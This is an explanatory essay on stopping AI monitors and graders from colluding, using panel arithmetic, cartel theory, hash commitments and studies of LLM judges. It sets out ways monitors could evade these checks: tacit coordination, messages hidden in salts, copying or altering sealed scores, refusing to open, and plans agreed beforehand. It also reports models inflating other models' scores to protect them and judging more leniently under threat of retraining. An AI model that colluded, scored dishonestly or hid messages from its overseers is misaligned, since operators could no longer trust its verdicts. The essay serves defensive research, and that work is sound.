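# Preventing Collusion Among AI Monitors with Commitments and Information Isolation

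## Why several AI monitors can fail together

AI developers use AI models to check other AI systems. A *monitor* checks another system's actions and approves or flags them. A *grader* scores an output, such as an answer or a piece of code, and most of what holds for monitors also holds for graders. Developers often assign several monitors to the same case so that one can catch what another misses, which works only if they don't all miss the same things. Monitors that coordinate with each other, or with the system they judge, can let through the cases they were meant to stop. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion*, a call for research proposals, defines collusion as "undesired cooperation". Monitors collude when they coordinate to serve themselves, or themselves and the system they judge, against the purpose of the people who run them.

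Most of the defences come from older fields. Cryptographers know how to seal a message so that its author cannot change it later. Voting theorists have studied ballots that prevent voters from proving to a vote-buyer how they voted, and economists have designed payments that make bribery expensive. Other researchers have studied how messages can be hidden and which channels can carry them. These methods rely on assumptions that a group of capable AI models might be able to break.

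### What monitors do today

The main reason to have machines do the checking is volume. The number of code changes merged each day into Anthropic's shared repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026). People cannot read that much code line by line, and they tire when they try. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, approve 93% of the permission requests they see and over time stop paying close attention to what they approve.

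AI models now do some of the approving. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a separate agent that stands in for the user whenever a coding agent tries to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment in which it may work freely. In the paper's illustrative count of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project, lets an AI reviewer approve code changes from the project's own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

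Other monitors watch an agent while it works. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* describes one that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation, though the action may already have finished by then. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of monitoring the company uses for its own internal traffic: probes that read a model's internal activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and finally people.

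Investigators also rely on AI after an incident. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent evaluation group, spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of the evidence from a hack by a swarm of AI agents, including some 1,300 transcripts. METR's staff were left wondering how they could know that their AI was telling them the truth about the other AI. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) judges that such methods largely work on today's systems. But they depend on properties that later systems may lack, such as reasoning in readable text.

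### Three monitors and one code change

Suppose an AI system, the *agent*, writes a change to a company's payment software. Three monitors, together called a *panel*, read the change, and each returns a *verdict* of approve or flag. The change goes live if all three approve, and a single flag sends it to an engineer. The company is the *operator*, which runs the monitors and acts on what they report.

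Real procedures are similar to this. Wang describes agents that hunt for bugs in parallel, verifiers that vote on each finding, and a classifier that decides by risk whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announced the reviewing tool, still reserved approval for people. The layers seem to help. Between June and September 2026, the team's merged changes more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. But a team reverts a change only when somebody notices a flaw, so the revert rate is a poor measure of flaws that reviewers let through on purpose.

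A panel of three monitors should miss fewer bad changes than a single monitor. If each monitor independently misses 10% of bad changes, all three miss the same one with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Out of 1,000 bad changes, the panel would let through one on average, compared with 100 for a single monitor.

Now suppose that there is a 2% chance, on any bad change, that the panel colludes to approve it. (The 2% is an illustration, not a measurement.) In those cases a miss is certain. In the other 98% the monitors work independently, as before. The miss rate becomes

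0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098,

or about 2.1%. That is 21 times the rate the operator was counting on, and collusion accounts for 95% of it. In general, with collusion probability *c*, individual miss rate *m* and *n* monitors, the panel misses *c* + (1 − *c*)*m*ⁿ of bad changes. Extra monitors shrink only the second term. A fourth takes the total from 2.098% to 2.010%, and no number of them takes it below 2%. Halving *c*, on the other hand, brings it to 1.1% with the original three.

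The floor at 2% assumes that every new monitor joins the collusion. A fourth monitor that stays out of it, with its usual 10% miss rate, catches nine in ten of the changes that the other three agreed to pass. The combined miss rate then drops to 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.0001, or about 0.2%. Adding one monitor that the others cannot recruit therefore lowers the miss rate more than adding any number that they can recruit. The voting rule also matters, because two colluders are enough to pass a change if the operator accepts two approvals out of three.

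### Shared errors, tacit coordination and deliberate collusion

Three monitors may all approve a bad change for any of several reasons. The most ordinary is shared error. Models that learned from similar data have similar blind spots, so all three monitors may overlook the same rounding bug. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent ones. Relying on the same evidence has the same effect. Three judges that all read one forged invoice are "one monitor counted three times", in the words of Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*. In these cases, no monitor has noticed the flaw and hidden it.

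*Tacit coordination* is coordination without messages, which happens because the parties reason alike or share an obvious default. Suppose the three monitors are copies of one model that was rewarded in training for agreeing with its panel. Each copy predicts that the other two will approve a doubtful change, so it approves the change too. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) warn in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that agents built on the same foundation model are more likely to converge on a Schelling point, the option that stands out to parties who cannot talk.

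In deliberate collusion, the monitors exchange messages or follow an earlier plan, and approve a change that they would otherwise flag. A low average rate of false approvals can then be misleading, because colluders can save their false approvals for the changes that matter most. Shared errors occur wherever the models happen to be weak, which may be on trivial changes. A 2% false approval rate is far worse if the approved changes contain backdoors than if they contain rounding bugs.

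There is evidence that AI agents can collude, but much less evidence on how often they would do so unprompted. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which simple pricing programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They also cite work by Motwani and colleagues in which language models hid secret messages in ordinary text. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) tests detectors on collusion that the experimenters induced by prompting or training, and lists collusion that arises without instruction as a next step for research. An operator therefore has good reason to treat *c* as more than zero but cannot yet estimate it well.

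Why monitors fail together may not matter much when choosing a voting rule. Zanolini models both colluding monitors and monitors with a common weakness as a set that fails together. But the cause matters a great deal when choosing a remedy. Using different models and different sources of evidence reduces shared errors. Blocking communication between monitors doesn't reduce these errors or prevent tacit coordination, which happens without communication. The operator may not know which problem it has, because similar training data and architectures can produce signs of coordination where there is none, as Idowu and colleagues point out.

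It also matters whether monitors collude with each other or with the agent. Without any involvement from the agent, three graders rewarded for agreeing with each other could settle on a default score and collect the reward whatever the quality of the work. A monitor can also collude with the agent through a *side contract*, a private deal such as a bribe for a false verdict. For example, the monitor could approve the agent's code change in exchange for a favourable review when their roles are reversed.

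These two forms use different channels. Monitors can do their job without talking to each other, so the operator can try to block all communication between them. But they have to read what the agent wrote, so the operator cannot cut them off from the agent. The code change is a channel from the agent to all three monitors at once, however well the operator separates them from each other. Zanolini notes that some designs hide the agent's reasoning from the monitor, or hide signals that monitors could use to collude. This narrows the channel but cannot close it, because the monitors need something to review.

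### What colluders need

Idowu and colleagues summarize economic research on cartels, which finds that collusion is easier when a small group meets repeatedly, its members can observe each other, the gains are large and mutual, outsiders find it hard to enter, and outside supervision is weak. The group also needs a way to detect and punish cheating by its members. A standing panel of monitors has some of these features by default. It is small, its membership is fixed, and it may judge thousands of cases a day.

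To collude, the monitors on a panel need three things: a shared plan, such as which changes to approve; a way to recognise the case or each other, so that each knows when the plan applies; and confidence that their partners will comply. That confidence matters because, under a unanimity rule, one honest flag defeats the plan and shows the engineer that the other two monitors approved something bad. None of this requires conscious scheming. The plan can be a disposition acquired in training, and the confidence can simply be an accurate prediction of what a similar model will do. Idowu and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent could collude without any internal state that amounts to knowing it is doing so.

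Four defences attack these needs at different points.

A *commitment* is a sealed message that hides its content until someone opens it and that its author cannot change after sealing. If every monitor seals its verdict before anyone opens one, no monitor can see how the others voted before choosing its own verdict. Monitors therefore cannot collude by following whoever votes first, and none can confirm that a partner has complied with a plan before doing so itself. They can still carry out a plan they agreed on beforehand.

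*Isolation* removes the channels monitors could use to exchange information during a case. This prevents them from forming a plan on the spot, and if isolation also hides who is on the panel, it makes partners hard to recognise. It does not change anything the monitors already had in common before the case, such as identical weights if they are copies of one model.

Receipt-freeness reduces colluders' confidence in each other. A *receipt* is anything that lets a monitor prove to someone else how it voted. A *receipt-free* procedure gives the monitor no usable proof, even if it seeks one, so an agent that offers a bribe cannot check whether the monitor voted as agreed. This conflicts somewhat with commitment, because the data that opens a sealed verdict can also serve as a receipt.

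If a monitor gains more by flagging the bad change than by keeping its side of a deal, its partners also have less reason to count on it. This incentive works only if the model responds to rewards and penalties, and warnings alone have not done much so far. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found that, in experiments with AI agents making market decisions, telling agents about monitoring generally reduced collusion only marginally. Collusion increased in one condition, where the prompt hinted at collusion and said that someone would monitor the agent's thoughts.

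### Where these defences sit among others

Regulators have many other tools against cartels. Idowu and colleagues sort them into five families and look for an AI version of each.

| Family | Against human cartels | Against colluding AI agents | Difficulties with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, debarment, prison | Lower rewards, loss of tools or channels, exclusion | Hard to trace collusion to one agent; a developer can redeploy a slightly altered model |
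| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first member to confess | Immunity or a bounty for the first agent to report | False reports; the agent may not represent what it does as collusion |
| Monitoring and auditing | Statistical screens of bids, audits | Logs of messages and actions, overseer agents, random audits | Similar models look coordinated even when they are not |
| Market design | Sealed bids, limits on signalling, help for new entrants | One-shot moves, restricted messages, delayed feedback, changing identities, a mix of models | Hinders useful cooperation; agents may signal through timing or the order of actions |
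| Governance | Independent observers, staff rotation | Separate oversight teams, rotation of models, staged release, shutdown | People cannot review millions of interactions a day |

In the mapping, commitment and isolation belong to market design and most closely resemble sealed-bid auctions. In an open ascending auction, cartel members can watch each other's bids and punish a defector at once, whereas a sealed bid lets a member undercut the agreed price and win the contract before the others notice. Similarly, by the time a monitor's partners learn that its sealed verdict broke their agreement, its flag has already stopped the code change. The mapping has no separate entry for receipt-freeness. The closest entries are delayed feedback and changing identities, which also make it hard to verify what a partner did. Incentives overlap with sanctions when they penalise a monitor and with leniency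 when they reward it for reporting the others.

Market design is attractive because it acts before collusion takes hold. Sanctions work only after someone proves collusion, and leniency needs a verifiable confession. In the European truck cartel, the manufacturer MAN revealed the scheme and escaped a fine of around €1.2 billion, while the other participants received fines totalling €2.93 billion. Human informants can give investigators documents and e-mails to check. An AI monitor that reports its partners may have only a summary or a probability to offer, and Idowu and colleagues expect such reports to be difficult to validate.

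Detecting collusion from outside is not yet a substitute for preventing it. Probes that read a model's activations had seemed close to solving detection on existing benchmarks, but *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* traced most of that success to flaws in the tests. The probes were mostly detecting the instruction to collude. With better controls, no detector could identify the decision to collude with a low false-alarm rate.

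The families can also interfere with each other. Idowu and colleagues warn that limits on communication may leave an agent with no easy way to report collusion it is part of. If an operator isolates its three code reviewers from each other but still hopes that one will confess, it has to keep a private channel open from each reviewer to the operator.

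## How commitment locks a verdict before others are seen

If the three code reviewers post their verdicts one after another in a shared thread, the later reviewers can follow the first. Sealing the verdicts prevents this, provided the seal has two properties.

### Hiding and binding

*Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (Damgård and Nielsen, 2008) compares a commitment to a locked box. A player writes a choice on paper, locks it in a box and gives the box to a receiver, but keeps the key. The receiver cannot see the choice until the player gives up the key (the *hiding* property), and the player can no longer change it (the *binding* property). On a panel, hiding prevents the other monitors from learning a monitor's verdict before it is revealed, and binding prevents that monitor from changing the verdict after committing to it.

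A digital commitment between two parties cannot be both hiding and binding against an adversary with unlimited computing power. Damgård and Nielsen prove this by considering two cases. Suppose a monitor seals the verdict "approve" together with a random number *r*, producing the commitment *C*. If no number *r*′ would produce the same *C* from the verdict "flag", an observer with unlimited computing power can try every possible number, find that none fits "flag", and conclude that the verdict was "approve". The commitment is then not hiding. If such a number exists, a monitor with unlimited computing power can find it and open *C* as "flag", so the commitment is not binding.

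The argument holds only if each party sees everything the other sends, so it fails when many parties hold pieces of the commitment or when the channel between sender and receiver is noisy. Otherwise, hiding or binding, or both, must depend on a limit on someone's computing power. This seems acceptable for verdicts, which only need to stay hidden until the whole panel has voted, and that may take minutes. Binding is more at risk, because a dishonest monitor can start looking for a commitment with two openings long before the case arrives.

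### Commit-reveal with a hash function

The usual way to seal a value uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the input, or to find two inputs with the same string. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation*, use one in CoEvalChain, a system in which separate people or organisations test the same language model and report its benchmark score. Applied to a panel of graders, the procedure has five steps:

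1. The operator gives every grader the same case and a deadline.
2. Each grader decides on a score *s* and draws a long random number *r*, called the *salt*.
3. The grader computes *C* = H(*s*‖*r*), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins *s* and *r* end to end. It publishes *C* and keeps *s* and *r* to itself.
4. After the deadline, when the operator accepts no more commitments, each grader publishes its opening, *s* and *r*.
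5. Anyone can now compute H(*s*‖*r*) and compare it with *C*. The operator counts only the scores whose openings match.

CoEvalChain stores the commitments on a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can rewrite, and a program on the blockchain checks them.

The salt is necessary because there are so few possible scores. If graders give whole-number scores from 0 to 10 and publish H(*s*) without a salt, a rival can compute H(0) through H(10) and see which of the 11 results matches the published one. For a verdict of approve or flag, two guesses are enough. If the grader adds a random 128-bit salt, the rival also has to guess the salt, which has 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible values. A computer testing a trillion salts a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all for a single score.

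Rotem (2023), in *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*, derives exact bounds for an idealised hash function whose outputs are truly random. If an observer computes the hash *q* times and the salt has *k* bits, the observer's chance of correctly guessing which of two values a commitment contains exceeds 1/2 by at most *q*/(2ᵏ − *q*). For a 128-bit salt and 2⁸⁰ computations, this limit is about 1 in 280 trillion.

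Binding depends on the length of the hash output instead. If the output has *n* bits, the chance of finding one commitment with two openings after *q* computations is at most about *q*²/2ⁿ. With a 128-bit output, this bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing after 2⁶⁴ computations, which a well-funded attacker can perform. With a 256-bit output, the chance after 2⁸⁰ computations is still at most about 2⁻⁹⁶. So a 128-bit salt should be used with a hash output of about 256 bits.

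Real hash functions are not truly random, and Rotem calls the step from the ideal function to a real one a heuristic. But nobody had yet broken a natural scheme that had a proof of this kind. An operator who learns of a weakness can also switch to another hash function. Very capable monitors might find a weakness before the operator does, but other parts of the procedure are easier to exploit.

The way a score and its salt are formatted can let a grader change its score after committing. If the software writes scores as ordinary digits and accepts salts of any length, a score of 1 with the salt 0583 and a score of 10 with the salt 583 both give the input 10583, so the grader can open the same commitment as either score. Writing every score with two digits, so that 1 becomes 01, fixes this.

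### What sealing prevents

Graders have a reason to copy each other when their pay depends on agreement. Bittensor is a network of online markets in which participants called validators score the work of others, called miners, and earn more when their scores match the consensus. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* reports that many large validators skipped the evaluation. They waited for the others' scores to become public, submitted the median (weighted by each validator's stake in the network), and earned more than any single honest validator.

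The payment rule in CoEvalChain illustrates how large the advantage of copying might be. It divides 100 tokens among the evaluators according to how close each score is to the median. Suppose five honest evaluators give scores of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a sixth reads them and submits a 7. Under the rule's strictest setting, the copier receives 28.7 tokens and the honest five receive 14.3 on average. The copier receives more because honest scores vary around the median, and someone who has seen them can submit the median itself.

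Sealing the scores prevents a grader from copying another grader's score or adjusting its own to the majority, because the other scores are unreadable strings before the deadline. A monitor also cannot change its verdict after sealing it. If a bad change brings down the company's payment system, a monitor that sealed "approve" cannot validly open its commitment as "flag".

A copier can still use old scores, however, so sealing works only if the right scores change while they are hidden, as Bittensor points out. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) likewise says that sealing should make copying unattractive only under certain conditions. Code reviewers face a new change each time, which makes old verdicts less useful to copy. But if 98% of changes are harmless, a monitor can seal "approve" every time without reading anything and still nearly always agree with an honest majority.

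### Copying a score without reading it

Someone can copy a commitment without knowing the value sealed in it. *Mutually Independent Commitments*, by Liskov, Lysyanskaya and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, who is selling something to Bob and commits to her lowest price. Bob publishes the same string as his commitment to his highest bid. After Alice opens her commitment, Bob can open his the same way, so his bid matches her price and she always sells at her lowest price.

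The same trick works against plain H(*s*‖*r*). The operator can reject identical strings or, better, have each grader include its name and the case number in the hash, so that another grader's opening no longer matches. This also makes it harder to prepare a commitment with two openings in advance, since the grader does not yet know the case number.

Some schemes allow subtler copying. A *Pedersen commitment* seals a number *x* as *C* = *g*ʳ*h*ˣ, where *g* and *h* are public elements of a mathematical group in which multiplying is easy but recovering an exponent is hard. It hides *x* unconditionally. But anyone can multiply *C* by *h*:

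*g*ʳ*h*ˣ × *h* = *g*ʳ*h*ˣ⁺¹

Some commitment schemes let a grader turn another grader's commitment to *x* into a valid commitment to *x* + 1. If one grader has sealed a 7, a rival can seal an 8 without knowing either number. When the first grader publishes 7 and *r*, the random value used to seal it, the rival opens its own commitment with 8 and the same *r*. Di Crescenzo, Katz and colleagues point out in *Efficient and Non-Interactive Non-Malleable Commitment* that a bidder in a sealed auction could use this method to always offer one more than a competitor.

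Hiding does not prevent this, because keeping one value secret does not make another value independent of it, as Dwork and Naor's *Non-Malleability* explains. This independence requires *non-malleability*, which roughly means that seeing one commitment does not help anyone produce a different commitment to a related value. Dolev, Dwork and Naor's *Non-Malleable Cryptography* introduced the property for encryption and extended it to commitments. Their commitment scheme needs no trusted party but takes many rounds of messages. The schemes of Di Crescenzo and colleagues need only one message, but a trusted party must publish the parameters beforehand. The party must be trusted because whoever picks *g* and *h* for a Pedersen commitment can pick them in a way that reveals the exponent linking them, and can then open a commitment to any value.

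A simpler repair also works for two parties. In the scheme from Liskov and colleagues, Alice commits first and Bob second, but Bob opens first. He cannot reuse Alice's opening because she has not yet revealed it, and she committed before he did, so she had nothing of his to copy. On a panel, this would mean that monitors open their verdicts in the reverse order of committing.

Most panels probably don't need these schemes, because a simple hash commitment should be enough if its input includes names and case numbers. A good hash function lacks the algebraic structure of Pedersen commitments, and nobody knows how to turn H(7‖*r*) into H(8‖*r*) without knowing *r*.

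### Refusing to open

A grader that cannot change its sealed score can still refuse to open it after seeing what the others opened. Liskov and colleagues accept that no protocol of this kind can prevent this, and their definition counts a refusal as a failure. Bittensor had this problem in practice. According to Bittensor's *Commit Reveal*, earlier versions relied on validators to publish their own openings. A validator could wait for the others and then open its scores only if they would improve its standing.

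The last party to open its commitment has the most to gain from withholding it. *Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) studies this problem in systems that combine several parties' sealed numbers into one random number. The last party can compute the result before anyone else and withhold its own number if it dislikes the outcome. The paper adds a second layer of commitments that randomises the order of opening, so that no party can arrange to be last. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because one party still opens last.

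The operator can decide in advance to count a monitor's missing opening as a flag, so that withholding an opening can never get a bad change approved. But under this rule alone, a dishonest monitor can still hide its verdict. If it sealed "approve" for a change it knew to be bad and then saw that another monitor had flagged it, it could refuse to open and leave no proof that it had approved the change. The operator should therefore treat a missing opening as a flag when deciding about the change, and as a fault when assessing the monitor. Outside parties can put down a deposit that they lose if they fail to open.

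The alternative is to leave the grader no choice about opening its commitment. Bittensor now encrypts the scores until a set time, when an independent network called Drand publishes the key. Until then not even the validator that submitted the scores can decrypt them, and afterwards it cannot keep them sealed. An operator that the graders trust can more simply collect each opening privately along with the commitment. Dwork and Naor note that opening becomes trivial when a judge can decrypt everyone's values. An operator that holds the openings knows all the scores before the deadline and must not pass them on.

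### Messages in the salt

A 128-bit salt has room for 16 characters of text. It is supposed to be random, but an encrypted message looks random too, so nobody can tell from the salt alone whether it hides a message. Once the graders publish their openings, they can read each other's salts, so they could use the salts from one case to share a plan for the next. *Collusion-Free Protocols* warns more generally that dishonest players can coordinate in secret through the messages a protocol requires them to broadcast.

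The operator can close this channel by drawing the salts itself and giving each grader a different one. With the salt fixed, the score fully determines the commitment, so the grader can choose only the score. The commitment still hides the score from the other graders, who don't know the salt, but the operator does know it and can find the score in at most 11 guesses. This is usually a good trade, since the operator asked for the score. The operator may also end up drawing the salts by default, because a language model would normally leave the salt and the hash to the software that runs it.

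### Plans made beforehand

A valid opening proves that a monitor fixed its verdict before the others became visible, but not that it reached the verdict honestly. If the three code reviewers already share a rule to approve whatever a certain agent writes, each of them commits to "approve" and every opening matches its commitment.

Yang and colleagues simulated how such a group could manipulate a benchmark. They took 100 scores that a small language model had received on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and replaced some of them with a common inflated score. When 10% of the reports were false, the combined score rose from 71.90 to 72.70, enough to overtake a competing model at 72.46. When half were false, the filter meant to remove outliers kept all 50 false reports and only 10 honest ones. The confidence interval also narrowed as the score became less accurate, so the manipulated score looked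 more reliable than the honest one. Commit-reveal would not have stopped this, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that false reports arranged in advance can satisfy their protocol.

Sealing therefore lowers *c* in the formula for a panel's miss rate only by preventing collusion that depends on seeing other verdicts during the case. Publishing the openings may even help monitors that agreed beforehand how to collude, because each can then check that its partners complied.

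### When an operator needs cryptography

An operator that runs all the monitors can get the same protection without a hash function. Its software collects the verdicts in a private log that no monitor can read or edit, and acts once all of them are in. Restricting access to the log provides hiding, and keeping its entries unchanged provides binding. The monitors can come from different vendors, as long as they exchange text only with the operator's software. This protection depends on the log being secure, so if the agent under review also maintains the company's logging software, the operator has to protect the log from the agent.

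Commitments become useful when someone has reason to distrust whoever keeps the log. Suppose the payment company loses customers' money and a regulator asks whether the monitors had flagged the faulty change. The company could have edited its log. If it had sent the regulator a commitment to each verdict when the monitors gave it, the regulator would be able to detect any later change. But the company could still have run the panel several times and committed only to the run it liked. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about CoEvalChain, where a matching commitment does not prove that an evaluator reported the score it obtained.

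The other case is a panel whose graders belong to different parties. Rival developers who judge each other's models would not want a competitor to see their scores first, and may not agree on who should collect them. CoEvalChain and Bittensor address this situation. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) applies commit-reveal to AI judges, fixing their scores before revealing whose answers they judged.

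The choice of repairs depends on who distrusts whom. A company that has to convince a regulator can still draw the salts and hold the openings itself, because the regulator needs the verdicts to stay fixed but doesn't need them hidden from the company. Rival developers would need a third party they all trust to do this, and that party could simply keep a log instead. Without one, they must rely on deposits or timed decryption to get the scores opened, and the salts remain a possible channel between them.

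## What sealed evaluation has done for AI judges

Commit-reveal hides each grader's score from the other graders. An evaluation can also withhold information from the grader itself, or from the developers of the model under test. Researchers, who usually call graders "LLM judges", have tested or proposed several kinds of sealing:

| Sealed item | Hidden from | Until | Meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
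| The author's name | The grader | It has fixed its score | Favouring some authors |
| The consequences of a score | The grader | The evaluation is over | Leniency |
| Other graders' verdicts | The grader | It has given its own | Copying and undue influence |
| The test questions | Developers of the tested model | They have frozen the model | Tuning the model to the test |
| The candidate answer, meaning the one under review | The grader | It has written its own answer | Approving an answer because it looks right |

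Most of this research aims at graders that are fairer and harder to fool, and collusion rarely comes up in it.

### The author's name and the consequences

In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh measured how much naming an answer's author changes a grader's scores. Three models answered 58 questions, half factual and half about politics or preferences. Seven models then scored the answers twice, once without the author's name and once with it. No model scored its own answers. Since the text stayed the same, any change in a score came from the name or from chance.

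The biggest reported shift was on questions about the "chip war", the international rivalry over advanced computer chips. When the graders were told that an answer came from a model called Sarvam M, GLM 5.1 scored it 7.00 points higher on average (p = 0.025) and Qwen3 32B 5.20 points higher (p = 0.043). Here p is the probability of a shift at least this large if the name made no difference. Across all political questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored GPT OSS 120B 1.56 points higher when told which model wrote the answer (p = 0.003), but this result is based on only nine answers.

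This is weak evidence of a general bias. The main results come from 36 tests, covering 18 pairings of grader and author on both subjective and factual questions. Three have p below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about two. A common correction for multiple tests divides 0.05 by 36, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0014, and none of the reported shifts meets it. On subjective questions, knowing the author raised scores in ten pairings and lowered them in eight. Pardasani and Singh call their study a pilot and want larger samples.

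Pardasani and Singh also built a commit-reveal procedure for blind grading. The grader's software seals the score on a blockchain before the answering model reveals its identity. Outsiders can check that the score came before the official reveal, but not whether the grader already knew which model wrote the answer. The researchers concede that the grader might recognise the model's style. They ran the bias experiment separately, in ordinary web sessions, so it doesn't measure how well the procedure works.

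Graders may have stronger reasons than reputation to favour an author. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight models tested acted to protect another model without being told to, and Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that this included inflating the other model's scores. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) proposes removing model names from everything a supervising model reads, though this defence is untested.

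Telling a grader what depends on its score can also make it lenient. *Context Over Content* (2026) compared 18,240 judgments by three graders on the same 1,520 responses. When the graders were told that low scores would lead to the evaluated model being retrained or decommissioned, their detection of unsafe content fell by up to 9.8 percentage points, a relative drop of 30%. Their written reasoning never mentioned the consequences, so an operator reading it would have found no sign of the bias. It therefore seems safer not to tell graders about the consequences.

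### Other graders' verdicts

In *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels*, Shu (2026) tested how easily AI graders follow each other. Seven graders, each from a different company, looked at an image, a question and two answers, and chose the better answer. Before giving a final verdict, each grader read a statement about the disputed detail, labelled as another grader's independent judgment. On the larger of two datasets, genuine mistakes by other graders overturned 23.6% of verdicts that had been correct. Shu also had another model write false statements, and these overturned 35.4%. The two sets of statements differed in length and style, which may explain some of the gap.

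Hiding the other graders' statements would have sacrificed little accuracy. Genuine statements, counting right and wrong ones together, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.05 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.66 to 2.78, so the true benefit may be zero.

Shu's defence still lets graders read each other's statements, but only after each has judged blind. If a quoted statement contradicts the majority of the other graders' blind judgments, the software discards it and keeps the grader's original verdict. This blocked 84.9% of the fabricated statements and reduced the accuracy loss they caused from 20.3 points to 0.5. The defence works only if the majority is honest. If most of the panel had agreed on a wrong answer beforehand, the same check would discard an honest grader's statement.

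An earlier paper on CoEvalChain, *InfiCoEvalChain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), combines sealed scores with deposits. Evaluators must deposit tokens before they can take part in the commit-reveal procedure. This makes it expensive for one party to enter under many names (a *Sybil attack*), but does much less against separate evaluators who have agreed on a score.

The results don't show what sealing contributes, because there was no unsealed version for comparison. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, repeated scores for the same model had a standard deviation of 1.67. Yang and colleagues reduced this to 0.28 by combining runs on different hardware and with different settings, but averaging ten independent runs would by itself reduce it to about 0.53. In a simulation of the payments, about 70 evaluators, or 3%, earned almost nothing because their scores were far from the median. The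 paper describes no dishonest evaluators in this simulation, so the rule may have penalised honest outliers.

### The test questions

Developers who know the test questions can tune a model to them. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes an exam in which organisers commit to the problems and developers to their models. A small committee collects the problems, encrypts them and publishes a hash of the archive. Developers know the rules and formats in advance, but not the types of problem. They freeze their models before the organisers reveal any problems. The organisers then run every model with the same software and afterwards publish the problems and the scoring code.

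The hash prevents the organisers from changing the problems unnoticed once they have seen the models. The freeze prevents developers from trying many versions on the exam and reporting only the best. Cruz and Aji cite research that found some companies privately tested up to 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before releasing one. They also cite an experiment that tested models on new school mathematics problems similar to those in a well-known benchmark. Accuracy dropped by up to 13%, which suggests that some models had learned the benchmark rather than the mathematics.

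Nobody has yet held such an exam, and parts of it would still depend on trust. A hash does not show whether a committee member leaked a problem. If a developer runs the model on its own servers, the organisers may not notice if the model changes after the freeze, so Cruz and Aji would report such models separately. An operator could set a similar exam for monitors from different vendors. It would measure whether a monitor can find bad code changes, but a colluding monitor might find them all and still approve one later.

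### Making the grader answer first

Without a reference solution, a grader may approve an answer because it looks right. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on school mathematics problems to win such a grader's approval, after restricting the model's reasoning so that it would make many mistakes. The share of answers that the grader approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. A panel of three graders from different model families, all of which had to approve an answer, still accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average over three runs.

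Zhou's remedy, called *commit-first judging*, is to make the grader write its own answer before it uses the candidate answer. This needs no hash, because the operator's software can record what the grader wrote. When Zhou only told the grader to recompute the solution, with the candidate answer in view, it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could still see the candidate answer. Hiding the candidate answer completely worked about equally well.

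The reason is simple. Suppose the grader reaches its own answer independently and approves only an exact match. It can then approve a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake, so

false approval rate ≤ 1 − share of problems the grader solves correctly.

Zhou's grader solved 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at 7%. A rate of 71.9% is about ten times that, so the grader that recomputed the solution cannot have worked independently of the answer it had read.

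The same formula implies that commit-first judging offers little protection when the grader cannot solve the problem. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested this and also checked whether the method is in use. None of the 24 relevant grader configurations shipped with eight popular evaluation frameworks used it. Nine had the grader work through the problem with the candidate answer already in view, as in Zhou's unsuccessful version. Gozel traced all nine to a single prompt through a copied typo.

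In the experiment, one model wrote 96 solutions to a programming task in 12 rounds of eight. The two best solutions from each round became the starting point for the next. Half of each solution's score came from tests that the search could use and half from the grader. Gozel counted the solutions that scored at least 0.8 but failed a separate set of hidden tests.

One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. With an ordinary grader, 90 of the 96 solutions in one run and 93 in the other scored well but failed the hidden tests. The winning program also merged intervals with a gap between them, turning (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4). The grader cited the faulty line as a reason for a perfect score. Commit-first judging reduced the number of these high-scoring failures to 0 of 96 in both runs. On another task, reading durations written as text, it increased the number from 37 and 41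 to 50 and 75.

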